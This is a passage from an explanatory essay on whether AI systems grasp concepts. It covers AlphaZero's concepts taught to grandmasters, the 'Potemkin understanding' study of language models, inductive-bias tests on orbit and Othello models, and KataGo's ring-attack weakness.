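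The researchers next used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student. For each concept, they chose the latest version that agreed with the final network on fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained it to imitate the final network on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. This test removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. They then removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts because the vectors could be rebuilt too easily from activations on human games, which suggested that the concepts were not new to people.

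As a control, they trained the student on positions picked at random from AlphaZero's games, and it improved significantly less. For the concepts whose results they show, 50 passes through a small set of examples brought the student to a level that AlphaZero had needed a further 10,000 to 250,000 training steps to reach. However, training on a concept's examples also improved the student's results on random positions more than the random training did. Part of the benefit may therefore come from the examples being good general lessons rather than from the particular concept.

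Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the concepts. Next, they saw AlphaZero's lines of play for the same puzzles, without explanation. Finally, they tried new puzzles. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
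| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players improved from 25% to 47%. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. The paper lists the fourth player's gain as 6 percentage points, but the counts give about 9.

Unlike the experiment with the student network, the experiment with grandmasters had no control in which players studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, so its result is less informative. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may have learned only to look for stranger moves, though they consider this less likely because grandmasters already search for such moves all the time. They present the result as a proof of concept.

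In one puzzle, the position of a single pawn should affect the choice of move. A grandmaster developed a bishop directly to e3. AlphaZero moved it to g5 first, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. In one of the lines that follow, White gives up the queen for two minor pieces and stands better because the pawn move has weakened Black's king. If the pawn had not moved, White would be lost. AlphaZero's choice therefore responds correctly to a small feature of the king's shelter, although its search could have found this without using a king-safety concept.

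The study is good evidence that some of AlphaZero's concepts apply beyond the positions where researchers found them. It is weaker evidence that AlphaZero uses a concept correctly across the concept's whole range. All the positions came from strong play, and the researchers used the same vector to select both the lessons and the tests. AlphaZero also supplied the answers, so if one of its concepts had a gap like KataGo's, the students would have learned that gap too.

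### Language models that define a concept and misapply it

Researchers can ask a language model to define a concept. A student who can define a haiku can usually recognise one, so an exam can test understanding with only a few questions. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) examines when this is enough.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" treats an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels each possible example as valid or invalid, with one correct function f*. A "keystone" is a small set of questions that a person can answer correctly only if their interpretation is f*. Keystones work because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. For example, someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it passes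 the keystone but its f differs from f* elsewhere. The term refers to the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. In that case, an exam designed for people is not a valid test for the model.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, the model had to classify examples, write new ones or edit existing ones. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in such a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't.

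Overall, the models failed 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. They gave the wrong label in about 27% of the classification tasks, a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where guessing scores 1. The models also judged examples they had written themselves. On the same scale, their inconsistency ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o, which contradicted itself in about a third of cases.

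The contradictions are the more troubling result, because a model that rejects its own example must be wrong at least once. A consistent error, by contrast, could come from a slightly different concept or a disputed label, and some labels here were judgements about psychological biases in Reddit posts. But the study gives no failure rates for people on the same tasks, only examples of mistakes that its authors think someone who understood the concept wouldn't make. Its comparison with human understanding therefore depends partly on an assumption about human error.

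These models date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages don't necessarily apply to current ones. *BilliardPhys-Bench* (2026), which asked models about moving billiard balls, found a similar gap. GPT-5.4 was good at predicting where the balls would end up but poor at working out the events along the way. The gap was much smaller for a version that reasoned for longer, and GPT-5.5 had the best overall score. If extra reasoning closes a gap, the model probably had the necessary knowledge but didn't apply it in its quicker answers.

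Targeted fixes can be as narrow in language models as in KataGo. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the probability of an event and, separately, of its not happening. The two should add up to 100%, but they were off by more than 20 points for 10.9% of questions. Telling the model to consider both versions reduced this to 2.9%. But its answers to rewordings of the same question became slightly less consistent, with large gaps rising from 12.5% to 17.3% of cases. GPT-4 is an old model, but the method can be used on any successor.

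In 2025, Keyon Vafa and other colleagues tested the inductive bias of sequence models, which is how a trained model tends to generalize when it learns a new task from a little data. A transformer trained on simulated planetary orbits predicted the planets' positions well. If it had learned Newtonian mechanics, it should have needed only a little further training to predict the forces on the planets. But after that training, its force predictions implied a false law of gravity, which changed with the sample of data. In Othello, models tended to treat different boards as alike if the boards allowed the same next moves.

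These tests show that a model can predict well without organising its knowledge around the concept a scientist would use, though it may still have learned something general. For example, an orbit is nearly an ellipse, and someone can continue an ellipse accurately without any idea of force. The Othello result is also compatible with the successful edits of Othello-GPT's internal board, because training a model only to predict moves does little to make it preserve distinctions that don't affect those moves.

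### Human gaps and the failures that count

Human experts also make mistakes in subjects they understand, so an error doesn't by itself rule out understanding. Four of the best chess players in the world failed three quarters of AlphaZero's puzzles before their lesson, though they clearly understand chess.

The pattern in the errors is more informative than their number. A player who overlooks a checkmate 15 moves deep has run out of calculation, and we would expect more mistakes as the line grows longer. Leela's dropped sacrifices are a less clear case because they reflect a bias towards safety that usually helps. KataGo's error depends on whether a surrounding group closes into a ring, which is not part of the concept of a living group. Amateurs find these positions easy, so a lack of calculation does not explain the error well.

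How a player learns from correction is also evidence of whether they understand. An amateur who is told how the ring attack works can defend against forms of it they have never seen. KataGo trained on many examples of the attack and still lost to slight variations. A person who needed a separate lesson for each size of ring would seem to have memorised the answers.

A successful attack doesn't by itself prove that a program lacks a concept. No human champion has faced an opponent that could play against a frozen copy of them for thousands of days of computing time, and such an opponent might well find strange weaknesses in people. But this doesn't explain away the ring attack, because people don't share KataGo's weakness and can see what is wrong with its judgement as soon as they know about the attack.

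The most damaging result for the claim that a network understands king safety would be that it judged hard attacks well but misjudged easy ones whenever an irrelevant detail changed, such as whether the king was on the kingside or the queenside. The case against understanding would be stronger if the network were confident in its errors and if training it on a few of them didn't correct the rest. Even then, the network would still be competent in other positions. KataGo, for example, still judges ordinary groups better than any professional, so its failures narrow the range of positions in which it can be said to have the concept.
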